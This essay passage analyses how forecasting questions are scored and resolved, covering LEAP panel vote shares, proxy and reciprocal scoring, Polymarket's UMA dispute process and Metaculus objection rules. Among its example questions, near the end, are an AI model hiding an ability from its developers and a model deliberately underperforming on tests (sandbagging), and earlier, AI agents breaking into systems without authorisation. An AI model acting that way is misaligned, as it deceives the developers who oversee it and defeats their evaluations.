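Suppose the question is what share of a 57-member panel will choose "rapid". She expects 49 members to choose it if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. She doesn't think any number in between is likely, but she has to give a single answer, and the best one depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, she should report the average, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 votes, or 37% of the panel. Under absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, she should report the median, which is 13 votes, or 23%.

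The match between this last figure and her 23% belief is a coincidence. If she thought the chance of rapid progress was 5% or 45%, she would still report 13 votes under absolute error, because the lower number would still be more likely. Murphy and colleagues score single-number predictions by squared error, so her best answer under their rule would be 37%.

Readers also can't tell from the 37% what the panellist thinks about AI. Another panellist might be certain that 21 of the 57 members will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because she thinks they made up their minds years ago. She could hold almost any belief about AI and still give nearly the same answer.

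### How a share of votes became a probability

The first LEAP paper made this mistake in a prominent place. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. On average, they expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", a scenario in which no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI and a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the original version of the paper reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave that the world would most closely match each scenario.

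Readers objected in an online discussion, which some of the paper's authors joined. One reader compared the figures to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning the election, but nobody would assume that her chance was 55%. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. Others probably did too, since the point about vote shares comes before several pages of scenario descriptions. The authors had also dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

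The two readings coincide under one assumption. If every panellist recognises rapid progress when it occurs, and none sees it when it hasn't, the share of votes will be either 100% or 0%. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance then expects an average share of 23%. Once the panel can split, the figures separate. Let s be the share that she predicts, a the share she expects if progress is rapid and b the share she expects if it isn't. Her belief in rapid progress is then (s − b)/(a − b). For a predicted share of 23%, this gives:

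| Share expected to say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected to say "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The reported 23% could fit a belief anywhere from 5% to 38%, depending on modest differences in what panellists think of one another. Nobody asked the panellists for the two conditional shares, so their beliefs can't be worked out from the reported figure.

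The authors asked about votes because they wanted to find out which experts forecast well. They can't score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" if people in 2030 still disagree, but they can score a prediction about a vote count. One author also argued that asking about votes helps separate a stubborn individual from the group. If Bob will call any amount of progress "rapid", a researcher learns little from his opinion, but Bob may still be able to predict what his colleagues will say. Another reader added that people are often more candid about what others think than about their own views.

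These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify describing the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. A single number also can't separate Bob's view of progress from his view of the panel as neatly as claimed. If Bob predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid", he may expect rapid progress, or he may have a low opinion of the panel.

The institute accepted the point, and the corrected version says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. One author maintained that the error made little difference to the paper's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems right for the paper as a whole, but the new wording can't show how panellists understood the question when they answered it.

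A better survey would also ask the plain question. Panellists could first give their own probability of rapid progress, which nobody would score, and then the probability that the panel will choose "rapid". This takes a little longer but keeps both pieces of information. The two are easy to merge, as the institute's summary of the AGI question shows again. The text explains that the forecast is about a majority of the panel, but the heading above it states that experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

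The votes may be hard to interpret. Panellists had to choose the best-matching scenario, with no option for "none of these", so "slow" also covers a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. One critic put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%, while one author said some people thought the world had already reached the slow scenario. Two people who disagree this much could both vote "slow" in December 2030, and the count would show them as agreeing.

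### Where should the threshold be?

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute still rule on many contested cases themselves. One arose on 12 June 2026, two days after the next LEAP survey closed, when the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute decided that the suspension didn't count, because the question was about restrictions on release and the models were already public. The ruling follows the wording, though someone who wanted to know when governments would start to intervene might have preferred a "yes".

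If a panel had voted on the case, the result would have depended on the threshold. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of the panel who will say that the directive counts is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Her probability that more than half will say so is (75 − 50)/30 = 83%. With the same expectations, her probability is 28% for a threshold of two thirds and zero for a threshold of 90%.

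When a question asks for a date, the choice of threshold can change the answer by years. Suppose that 40% of a panel agrees in 2030 that AGI exists, and that agreement rises by ten percentage points a year. A threshold of at least half would be met in 2031, two thirds in 2033 and 90% in 2035. LEAP's threshold of "more than 50%" would not be met until 2032, because agreement would be exactly 50% in 2031. Two surveys with different thresholds could therefore publish median dates four years apart even if their panellists had identical expectations about AI.

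A majority is the natural threshold for finding out when the balance of expert opinion changes. Someone deciding whether to impose emergency rules might want a lower threshold, because by the time most experts agree that a dangerous capability exists, it may have existed for years. A historian would probably want a higher one, since 51% agreement doesn't settle a question.

Thresholds also magnify small polling errors. Suppose 200 people answer a poll and are in effect a random sample of a profession in which 47% agree that AGI exists. There is about an 18% chance that more than half of them will agree. If an organiser polls a fresh sample every year for five years and opinion doesn't change, the chance of at least one majority is about 63%. A question about the first year in which a majority agrees will therefore tend to resolve too early, and more frequent polling makes this worse. Asking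 the same people each time would reduce the fluctuation, and requiring a majority in two successive polls would cut the 63% to about 11%.

The organiser could avoid the threshold and score forecasters on the share of panellists who agree. A forecaster who said 52% would then lose almost no points if the result was 49%. But many users want a plain "yes" or "no", particularly if a decision depends on the answer, such as introducing a safety rule once experts agree that a capability exists.

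### Voters who are also forecasters

The people who vote in December 2030 may include people who have predicted how the vote will go. A panellist who said in 2025 that few of her colleagues would choose "rapid" has a small reason not to choose it herself. With 339 voters, one vote moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the temptation is weak unless the result is close to a threshold or many panellists made the same forecast. (It is much stronger where token-holders with money on a market can vote on its outcome.)

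The institute told panellists that it would collect the 2030 votes with a metric that rewards truthful answers. It has a simpler safeguard for some other questions. If nobody credible reports scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the institute will consult at least three experts from outside the LEAP panel. For the panel votes, it could similarly recruit voters who had never made a forecast, but a second panel would cost money and might differ from the one forecasters had in mind.

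### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

A question about 2100 won't be answered in time to show which forecasters to trust this year. Some questions can never be answered, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score forecasts against other forecasts. A panel's opinion then serves as the measure of accuracy as well as the outcome.

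Witkowski and colleagues set out one method, proxy scoring, in 2017. It keeps the formula of the Brier score but replaces the outcome with a stand-in that is already available, such as the average forecast of a good crowd. If the forecaster reports p and the stand-in turns out to be g, her penalty is (p − g)². When she doesn't yet know g, her expected penalty is

(p − m)² + v,

where m is the value of g that she expects and v is its variance, which she can't affect. She therefore does best by reporting m. If she thinks the crowd will be right on average, m equals her own probability and she has every reason to be honest. If she thinks the crowd is biased, she does better by copying the bias. Witkowski and colleagues tried the method on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, and found that it could compete with ordinary scoring when there were only a few questions to go on.

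In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, two groups of skilled forecasters each predict the other's median forecast and are scored against it. If the members of one group believe that the other is working hard to get the right answer, their best strategy is to do the same. Murphy and colleagues cite the 2021 work as evidence that similar combined expert forecasts turn out to be accurate. They list reciprocal scoring as a possible metric for LEAP, but in 2025 the institute was still running experiments to decide which metric to use.

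Both methods can reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster has read an unpublished safety report and now puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She expects the other group, whose members haven't seen the report, to have a median of 5%. If she is right about the median, her penalty for an honest answer is (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, while her penalty for answering 5% is zero. She therefore has a reason to withhold information that would have improved the forecast. In the extreme case, both groups could answer 50% to every question and everyone would get a perfect score.

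This problem is serious for AI safety because the important evidence is often inside a few companies. The problem is smaller if forecasters can share their reasons before the other group answers, because the woman with the report could then persuade people. LEAP collects written reasons and gives prizes for the best, which may help, though the prizes reward good arguments whether or not they change anyone's mind.

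Other methods try to protect minority views. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If the average prediction is that 10% will say that AGI exists, and 20% do say so, those respondents earn a bonus of ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69. The 80% who say it doesn't exist score ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12, because the average prediction for their answer was 90%. A respondent who goes along with the majority against her own opinion may therefore lower her score. Choice matching, another candidate for LEAP, rewards people partly for their own predictions about the group and partly for the predictions of those who gave the same answer. That gives a respondent a reason to choose the same answer as the people whose views are most like hers.

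These rules are harder to explain than the Brier score. Forecasters who don't follow the logic may ignore it or try to guess what the organisers want. The confusion over vote shares suggests that this is a concern even with an expert panel. The institute seems to agree, since it wants a metric that encourages accuracy and that forecasters can understand.

### Does predicting other people show good judgment?

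The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested intersubjective accuracy on questions about humanity's survival. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted those of other participants. Among both experts and superforecasters, those who predicted others' estimates more accurately tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction.

One explanation is that people who understand other forecasters are good at forecasting generally, so their lower estimates deserve more weight. Another is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which could produce the same pattern without any difference in judgment. If most participants put the risk at around 1%, someone who also says 1% will predict the group well with no special insight, while someone who says 20% will probably guess too high. The second person would score poorly for holding an unusual opinion,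 even if the risk really was 20%.

We could test these explanations by checking whether the people who predicted others well also did better on questions that have real answers. Comparing the two groups as a whole doesn't help much. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. The near-term record therefore gives no strong reason to prefer one group's view of the long-term risks. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate about the next three years, it might have no special insight into the next hundred.

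## Does a period for objections correct wrong resolutions?

Any judge, panel or platform can get a resolution wrong, so some platforms allow a fixed period for objections before a result becomes final. This works well for correcting careless mistakes, as long as someone who stands to lose money notices in time. It helps less when people disagree about what a question means, and very little when the decisive evidence comes out months later, as can happen after an AI incident.

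The most developed example of an objection period is on Polymarket, which settles everything except simple bets on prices through UMA, a system that runs an "optimistic oracle". In blockchain jargon, an oracle supplies computer programs with facts about the outside world. An optimistic one accepts any proposed answer unless someone stakes money to dispute it in time.

### From proposal to payout

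A Polymarket share pays $1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses. To settle a market, a proposer names the winning side and puts up a bond, which she loses if her answer turns out to be wrong. These are the steps and usual amounts, according to Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs*:

| Step | Who can act | Time allowed | Money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Approved proposers in restricted markets, otherwise anyone | Once the outcome is known | $750 bond |
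| First challenge | Anyone | 2 hours | $750 bond |
| Second proposal and challenge | The same people as before | 2 hours for the challenge | $750 bond on each side |
| Debate | Anyone, on the chat service Discord | 24 to 48 hours | None |
| Vote | Holders of UMA's token who have staked it | About 48 hours | 0.1% of the voter's stake |

If nobody challenges the first proposal, the market pays out after about two hours. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and the market goes to a vote only if someone challenges that one too. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle.

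Token-holders also vote on the first disputed proposal, but only to decide who gets the bonds. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited new software connecting Polymarket to UMA, found that the latest round settles the market regardless of the vote on the earlier one. The auditors describe this as intended. If nobody challenges the second proposal, a market can therefore pay out on an answer that the voters later reject.

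Voters have 24 hours to submit a hidden vote and another 24 to reveal it. Each staked token counts as one vote. An answer wins if voters cast at least 5 million tokens and the holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Besides "yes" and "no", voters can decide that the proposal came too early. If the question can't be answered, they can also choose 50–50, which Polymarket describes as rarely used. It pays 50 cents on every share, so someone who bought "yes" at 12 cents makes 38 cents per share instead of just getting a refund.

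Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit a market to approved proposers, though its documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them accurate. The list was partly a response to some people talking newcomers into making wrong proposals, then disputing them to collect the reward. In the list's first month, wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The list had 177 addresses by November 2025.

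Few proposals meet any objection. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a dispute rate of about 1.3% before the restriction. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 that Polymarket had listed by October 2025, or 0.4%, though some of the listed events had not yet resolved.

These figures show that the system takes little effort to run, but they are weaker evidence that its results are correct. A wrong proposal that nobody challenges becomes the official result, and UMA presumably counts it as correct in its accuracy statistics.

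### When does a challenge pay?

Suppose a trader sees a proposal that she thinks is wrong. Let B be the bond, R the reward for a successful challenge, S the amount her shares would gain if the result changed, c the cost of her time and q her chance of winning. She gains S + R if she wins, loses B if she doesn't, and spends c either way. A challenge is worth making if

q(S + R) > (1 − q)B + c,

which is the same as q > (B + c)/(S + R + B).

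The bond is $750 and the winner's reward is probably $250, though published accounts of the reward differ. An older Polymarket page gives it as half the loser's bond, or $375. According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, that rule applies to version 3 of the oracle, whereas version 2 deducts a fixed fee from the bond and pays half of the rest. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) describes Polymarket's contract as a modified version 2. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* gives the reward as $250, which is what version 2 would pay if the fee were $250.

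With that reward, and ignoring the cost of her time, the trader needs the following chance of winning:

| What her shares would gain | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| $500 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 12.5% |
| $200,000 | 0.4% |

(With a reward of $375, the figure for someone without shares would be two thirds.)

The first row is a reason to doubt that disinterested experts will correct mistakes. A computer security researcher might be certain that an AI agent's break-in met a market's criteria, but give only a 70% chance that token-holders would agree that the harm was "serious". If she owns no shares, she should expect to lose money by objecting. If she also has to spend an hour reading the rules, and values that hour at $50, she needs an 80% chance of winning to break even.

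Every wrong result on Polymarket costs somebody money, but the losses may be spread across many traders. Suppose a correction has a 50% chance of succeeding and would gain 100 traders $20 each. Objecting alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were at least about 74%, so nobody objects. If the traders could pool their $2,000 in potential gains, a 25% chance would be enough.

The bond hardly matters to someone with a large position. A trader whose shares would gain $200,000 has a financial reason to challenge even if she is almost sure that the proposal is correct. Challenging both proposals would double the bonds at risk, but a 1% chance of winning would still be enough to justify it. A dispute in a big market is therefore a sign that somebody has a lot to lose, but only weak evidence that the result is wrong.

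Raising the bond would discourage some of these hopeless challenges, but it would also deter honest traders with modest stakes. With a $10,000 bond and the same fee, the trader with $5,000 to gain would need about a 50% chance of winning to justify a challenge, instead of 12.5%, and she would have to find $10,000 within two hours. UMA acknowledges this trade-off and does not say exactly how high a bond should be.

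Paying challengers the loser's whole bond would give bystanders more reason to object, but it would also let dishonest proposers escape the penalty. A proposer who had lied and feared exposure could dispute her own answer before an honest challenger did and get all her money back. With a $250 reward instead, doing this costs her $500.

### Voters with money on the result

Once a dispute reaches a vote, the outcome depends on what token-holders gain from voting honestly. UMA penalises those who vote with the losing side or don't vote, and shares the penalties among those who vote with the winning side. So, as with the panels in the last section, each voter has a reason to predict how the others will vote. UMA expects voters to choose the true answer because independent, well-informed people are most likely to agree on it. That seems right for the score of a football match, but less so for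 questions that depend on words such as "serious", where the most predictable answer may be whichever one the loudest people on Discord prefer.

The penalty is also small compared with what some voters can win. A voter with $100,000 of staked tokens loses about $100 for being in the minority. If she also holds shares that would gain $10,000 from a "yes", she does better by voting "yes" whatever she believes, as long as her vote raises the chance of that result by more than about one percentage point.

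UMA's main defence is that large voters would lose money by corrupting a vote. They can't withdraw staked tokens for a week, and the tokens might lose most of their value if people noticed the corruption. An attacker would need 65% of staked tokens, not 65% of all tokens as UMA says, so an attack would be cheaper than UMA suggests if many holders don't stake. The defence is strongest against flagrant lies, such as naming the wrong winner of an election. It is weaker in contested cases, where nobody can prove that a voter was dishonest and the token's price may hardly move.

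In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of UMA voters based on blockchain records. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

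The newspaper's findings don't show how often a conflict of interest changed a result, since one small voter with a stake may have made no difference. But the concentration of votes is a serious problem by itself, because ten wallets with slightly over half the votes can stop any answer they oppose from reaching the 65% threshold, even though they can't reach it alone.

According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), one actor used 25% of the voting power in March 2025 to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. This was almost certainly the market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. A quarter of the votes is well short of the required 65%, so other voters must have given the same answer. They may have agreed with it, or they may have guessed how a large holder would vote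 and done the same to avoid the penalty.

A voter known as "Scout" has defended voting on markets in which he holds a position, which he admitted to doing regularly. A group called UMA.rocks removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point that traders are often informed, since people with money on a market have usually read its rules, but a council can have informed members without letting them bet. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and said improvements are coming.

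Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, settles disputes itself under rules it files with a US regulator. That removes anonymous voters, but leaves the decision to a company that may care how its customers react.

### A suit, a peace agreement and 32 bitcoin

Polymarket's largest disputes have mostly been about the meaning of words. In one market, with more than $200 million in trading, traders bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and that the pieces didn't match. People proposed both "yes" and "no", others disputed both answers, and the token-holders chose "no".

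Losing traders blamed the concentration of votes, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation. The result can be explained without manipulation, because plenty of people would honestly disagree about whether the outfit was a suit. *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (Protos, 2026) notes that several news outlets had called it one. The objections ensured that many people considered the question, but they couldn't supply a definition that the question's author had left out.

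A dispute over peace between the United States and Iran involved even more money. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the market required a "permanent" peace, while the two governments had reached only an interim agreement. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* reports that the market nonetheless resolved to "yes". Losing traders pointed out that the memorandum of 14 June committed the two sides to 60 more days of talks on a final agreement. One of them calculated that seven large holders, out of 565 participants, had controlled more than half of the votes. An analysis found at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" and voted for it.

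The dispute that bears most directly on AI incidents was about when people learnt of an event. The market asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. It drew more than $60 million in trading. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) and The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) give most of the sequence:

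- Between 26 and 31 May, Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million.
- The deadline passed at 11:59 pm New York time on 31 May, when the sale was not yet public.
- A proposer answered "no". On 1 June, Strategy disclosed the sale in a filing with the US securities regulator.
- Traders disputed the "no". A second proposer also answered "no", and traders disputed that too.
- Polymarket added a note to the market, also on 1 June, stating that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify".
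- On 3 June, token-holders with 98.6% of the voting power chose "no".

The objection window worked in one respect. According to Protos, the first "no" came before people had noticed the filing, and the dispute gave them time to consider it. But Polymarket's note left the voters little to decide. One trader, willo2, argued that they had to ratify the result even if they found it ridiculous, because it was now part of the rules. Voters also lose money for disagreeing with one another, which gave them a strong reason to follow an official note. The 98.6% vote is therefore poor evidence that "no" was the better reading of the original question.

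Polymarket's rules don't allow a clarification to change "the fundamental intent of the question". The dispute was over whether this one did. Traders could challenge the proposals but had no formal way to challenge the clarification. Galaxy Research, which analyses cryptocurrency markets, suggested making the criteria final when a market opens. That would have prevented the change, but voters would still have had to decide whether an unannounced sale counted.

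The choice between the two readings can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a trader on 30 May thought there was an 80% chance that Strategy would sell by the deadline, but only a 10% chance that a sale, if it happened, would become public in time. Her best forecast was 80% if the question was about the sale, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% if it was about public confirmation. She could not have learned which forecast to give by researching Strategy's finances.

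After the objections, traders William Wood and Thomas Bush sued Polymarket in New York in July. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they argue that the company changed the question after the event and kept trading open afterwards. Wood, the trader known as willo2, says he lost $500,000. Cryptoast's *Pourquoi près de 1 900 traders portent-ils plainte contre Polymarket ?* (2026) reports 1,869 claimants with estimated losses of $6.5 million, but Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) mentions only two investors.

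### Objections without a bond

A forecaster who finds a flaw in a Metaculus question can object for free by writing a comment and tagging the administrators. The administrators may then clarify the wording, and are most willing to do so when the question opened recently or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning. Otherwise, they often cancel the question.

Metaculus encourages people to complain early. It applies a higher standard of evidence when someone first says after a question has closed that its criteria are unclear, or disputes a resolution that has been announced, unless somebody raised the problem while forecasting was open. This is sensible because by then people often know which reading would improve their scores, so their objections are less credible than those of people who can't yet tell whether objecting will help them.

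The rule is harder to meet on AI questions than on most others, though. In 2025, few forecasters would have foreseen the doubt about "without authorisation" that Anthropic's tests later raised. It would be fair for an administrator to relax the rule if a careful reader could not have been expected to spot the problem earlier.

Metaculus can also change a resolution after it has taken effect. Some questions say in advance that this may happen. For example, an election question might resolve on the first reported result, so that forecasters get their scores promptly, and change if the final count differs. Metaculus may also correct a resolution that was wrong "given the information available at the time". Read literally, that covers a resolution where the administrator overlooked a published report, but perhaps not one where the administrator ruled correctly on everything known at the time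 and learnt more three months later.

When objections are free, a computer security researcher who holds no shares can challenge a resolution by writing a comment, which takes time but no money. Free objections also let in many weak complaints, and the administrators who rule on them may belong to the same small team that made the original decision. On Polymarket, the token-holders who rule on disputes are at least different people from the person who proposed the resolution. A platform could let anyone object for free and send serious objections to a judge who had no part in the first ruling.

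### How long should people have to object?

UMA says a two-hour objection period is usually enough when a question is easy to check and users want their money quickly. It recommends longer periods for cases such as insurance claims, where payouts are rare and large, the facts take thought to assess, and a delay of a day or more does little harm. Questions about AI incidents resemble insurance claims in all of these ways, but even a few days may be too short for them.

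Suppose an AI agent breaks into a government health portal in June, and the public learns of it in September. A market on whether such a break-in would happen by 30 June would settle as "no" in early July. On Polymarket, the two-hour objection period would pass without a dispute because the public would have no evidence of the break-in. Even a full round of disputes would end more than a month before the news came out.

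The delay affects what forecasters should report from the start. In this example, a question asks whether a serious incident will happen before 1 January 2028, and the true chance is 10%. The second column below gives invented figures for the share of such incidents that become public before the window closes. If the question resolves "yes" only when the evidence arrives by then, the best forecast is 10% multiplied by that share. The last column shows a cost of waiting for traders whose money stays locked up.

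| Window after the deadline | Incidents public by then (invented) | Best forecast | Apparent chance of "yes" if everyone is sure of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| One month | 60% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Three months | 80% | 8% | 1.2% |
| One year | 95% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

The last column assumes that traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Somebody certain of "no" would then pay only about 95 cents at the deadline for a share that pays $1 a year later, and a reader could mistake the missing 5 cents for a chance of "yes". For a rare catastrophe, this error could be larger than the probability the market is supposed to measure. An exchange can reduce it by paying interest on the locked money. A website that awards points instead of money doesn't have this problem, so it can wait much longer.

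For many questions, the platform could publish a provisional "no" soon after the deadline, score the forecasts and set a date, perhaps a year later, to review the result. If the answer turned out to be wrong, the platform could easily change the scores, but it would be hard to recover money that traders had already withdrawn.

For users who can't wait, UMA's documentation suggests that somebody else pay them at once and collect the money later. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 3% chance that new evidence will reverse a provisional "no" within a year. If she wants a 5% return, she would pay at most 0.97/1.05, or about 92 cents, for a share that pays $1 if the "no" survives. The seller gets most of the money immediately, and the buyer takes on the risk of reversal.

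For this to work, the criteria need one date for the event and another for the evidence. Wording such as "The break-in must occur before 1 January 2028, and reports published before 1 January 2029 count" would have prevented the argument over Strategy's bitcoin. Metaculus already separates the two in questions that ask when something will happen. Forecasters predict the date an event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later.

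A fixed window still favours companies that disclose slowly, since a report published one day after the window closes can't change the resolution. Courts have a similar problem with injuries that victims don't notice at first, and in many legal systems the time limit for some claims starts when the victim discovers the harm. A forecasting platform could likewise accept objections for 30 days after important evidence becomes public, with a final limit of two or three years so that scores eventually become final.

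Even a long objection period works only if somebody finds the evidence, and Anthropic's incidents were found only because the company searched its own test records. If a question depends on records like these, its judge could write to the main AI companies before the period ends and ask whether they know of a qualifying case. A company could refuse to answer or mislead the judge, but it would at least have to decide how to respond.

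## What does it do to a forecast if doubtful cases count as "no"?

A judge can read every report, wait until the objection period ends, write to the AI companies and still not know what happened. Most platforms have a rule for such cases, and the usual answer is "no". Forecasters who know this will lower their forecasts by the chance that the event happens but nobody can prove it. That chance is close to zero for an election, but for harm done by AI agents it could be larger than the chance that the event happens and can be proved.

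### Options for an undecided question

An undecided question can resolve "no" or "yes" by default. The platform can also annul it, in which case nobody gets a score, or split the payout between the two sides, for example 50–50. Metaculus has a fifth option, "Ambiguous", for when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict or a data source has shut down. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question isn't. Until April 2023, it resolved both kinds of question as ambiguous. One of them was about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, which the question's writer hadn't known. The facts were clear, so Metaculus would presumably annul the question today.

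The invented question about unauthorised AI agents should resolve as "Ambiguous" if investigators disagree about whether an agent or a human hacker broke into a hospital. It should be annulled if everyone agrees that the agent did it but the criteria don't make clear whether it acted "without authorisation". Forecasters get no score in either case, so the distinction matters more to question writers, who need a better source of evidence after an ambiguous resolution and better wording after an annulment.

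Polymarket's rules strongly favour "no" in doubtful cases. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a summary of past rulings by UMA's token-holders, gives "no" as the usual default when someone claims after the deadline that an earlier event qualified. In markets on US executive orders, the order must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, by noon the next day. Otherwise the market resolves "no", even if the president signed the order. One of its earthquake markets was less strict and allowed another credible source if the US Geological Survey hadn't listed a qualifying earthquake within a week of the deadline.

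On Manifold, moderators first ask the market's creator to decide. If that fails, three moderators must all agree that the evidence favours one reading, or they cancel the market. Some creators write a preference for "no" into their criteria. The Manifold market on AI systems that break into restricted systems defaults to "no" in 2046, and until then its judges are instructed to lean towards not counting "very ambiguous or thinly documented incidents".

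Kalshi's rules allow an uneven split. If missing data make an outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi divides the money in the way it considers fair. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi can use the last traded price, and that a committee of its board can make binding rulings. InGame, a gambling news site, quotes a last-price clause from a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader. If he left solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death. If that price were 30 cents, each "yes" share would pay 30 cents and each "no" share 70.

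### Questions with only one way out

Metaculus warns question writers about imbalanced outcomes. Some questions will probably resolve "no" whatever happens, because the burden of proof is so high or the evidence would take so much research to find. Metaculus accepts some of these questions if there is a clear way for them to resolve "yes" and a clear way for them to resolve "no". It is more worried about questions with no clear way to resolve "no", which can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled.

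For example, one discovery would be enough to answer "yes" to the question "Will any AI model hide an ability from its developers in 2027?", but nobody could examine every model thoroughly enough to establish a "no". If Metaculus annulled the question whenever no case came to light, a forecaster who put the chance of a discovery at 10% would get her best expected score by reporting 100%, because she would be scored only if the answer was "yes".

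Questions about human extinction have the opposite problem. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example of a market that can never resolve, and Manifold normally won't subsidise such markets. A trader who bets on extinction can't collect if she is right, so even if she thinks the risk is 20%, she has no financial reason to pay anything for a "yes" share.

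A default of "no" fixes the question about hidden abilities by giving it an answer when nothing comes to light. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* uses this default. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse on a test than one could.) The question resolves "yes" if one of five AI companies, or a named auditor such as METR, confirms that a model did this between February 2026 and the end of 2027 without instructions. If "no such confirmed instance is reported by the resolution date, the question resolves NO". A forecaster can then give a sensible answer, although it will be the probability that sandbagging is confirmed rather than the probability that it happens.

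### One event, five best forecasts

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, the case is contested half the time. If it doesn't, something else leads to a contested case 5% of the time. Among 1,000 questions like this, a forecaster should expect:

- 150 events that everyone accepts;
- 150 real events that are contested;
- 35 contested cases in which the event didn't happen;
- 665 questions on which everyone agrees that nothing happened.

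Her best forecast depends on how the platform treats the 185 contested cases. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome, with a 50–50 split counted as 0.5.

| Rule for contested cases | Calculation | Best forecast | Error if a reader takes it for the chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 150/1,000 | 15% | Misses half of the real events |
| "Yes" | (150 + 150 + 35)/1,000 | 33.5% | Includes 35 events that never happened |
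| Annulment | 150/(150 + 665) | 18.4% | Assumes the cancelled questions were like the rest, though most were real events |
| 50–50 split | (150 + 0.5 × 185)/1,000 | 24.3% | Counts each contested case as half an event, though 81% were real |
| Judge who is right in 80% of contested cases | (150 + 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 35)/1,000 | 27.7% | Misses 30 real events and includes 7 false ones |

The forecaster has the same beliefs about the world in every row. But a proper score favours the forecast that matches the recorded data, including any errors in them, as *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains. This is presumably why *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that wrong or ambiguous resolutions make scoring rules "not strictly proper".

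A forecaster who reports the true probability of 30% will look like an alarmist when doubtful cases count as "no". Only 15% of her questions will resolve "yes", and her average Brier score will be 0.150, worse than the 0.1275 of a colleague who reports 15%. Anyone choosing forecasters by their scores would prefer the colleague, although both may know the same amount about the event.

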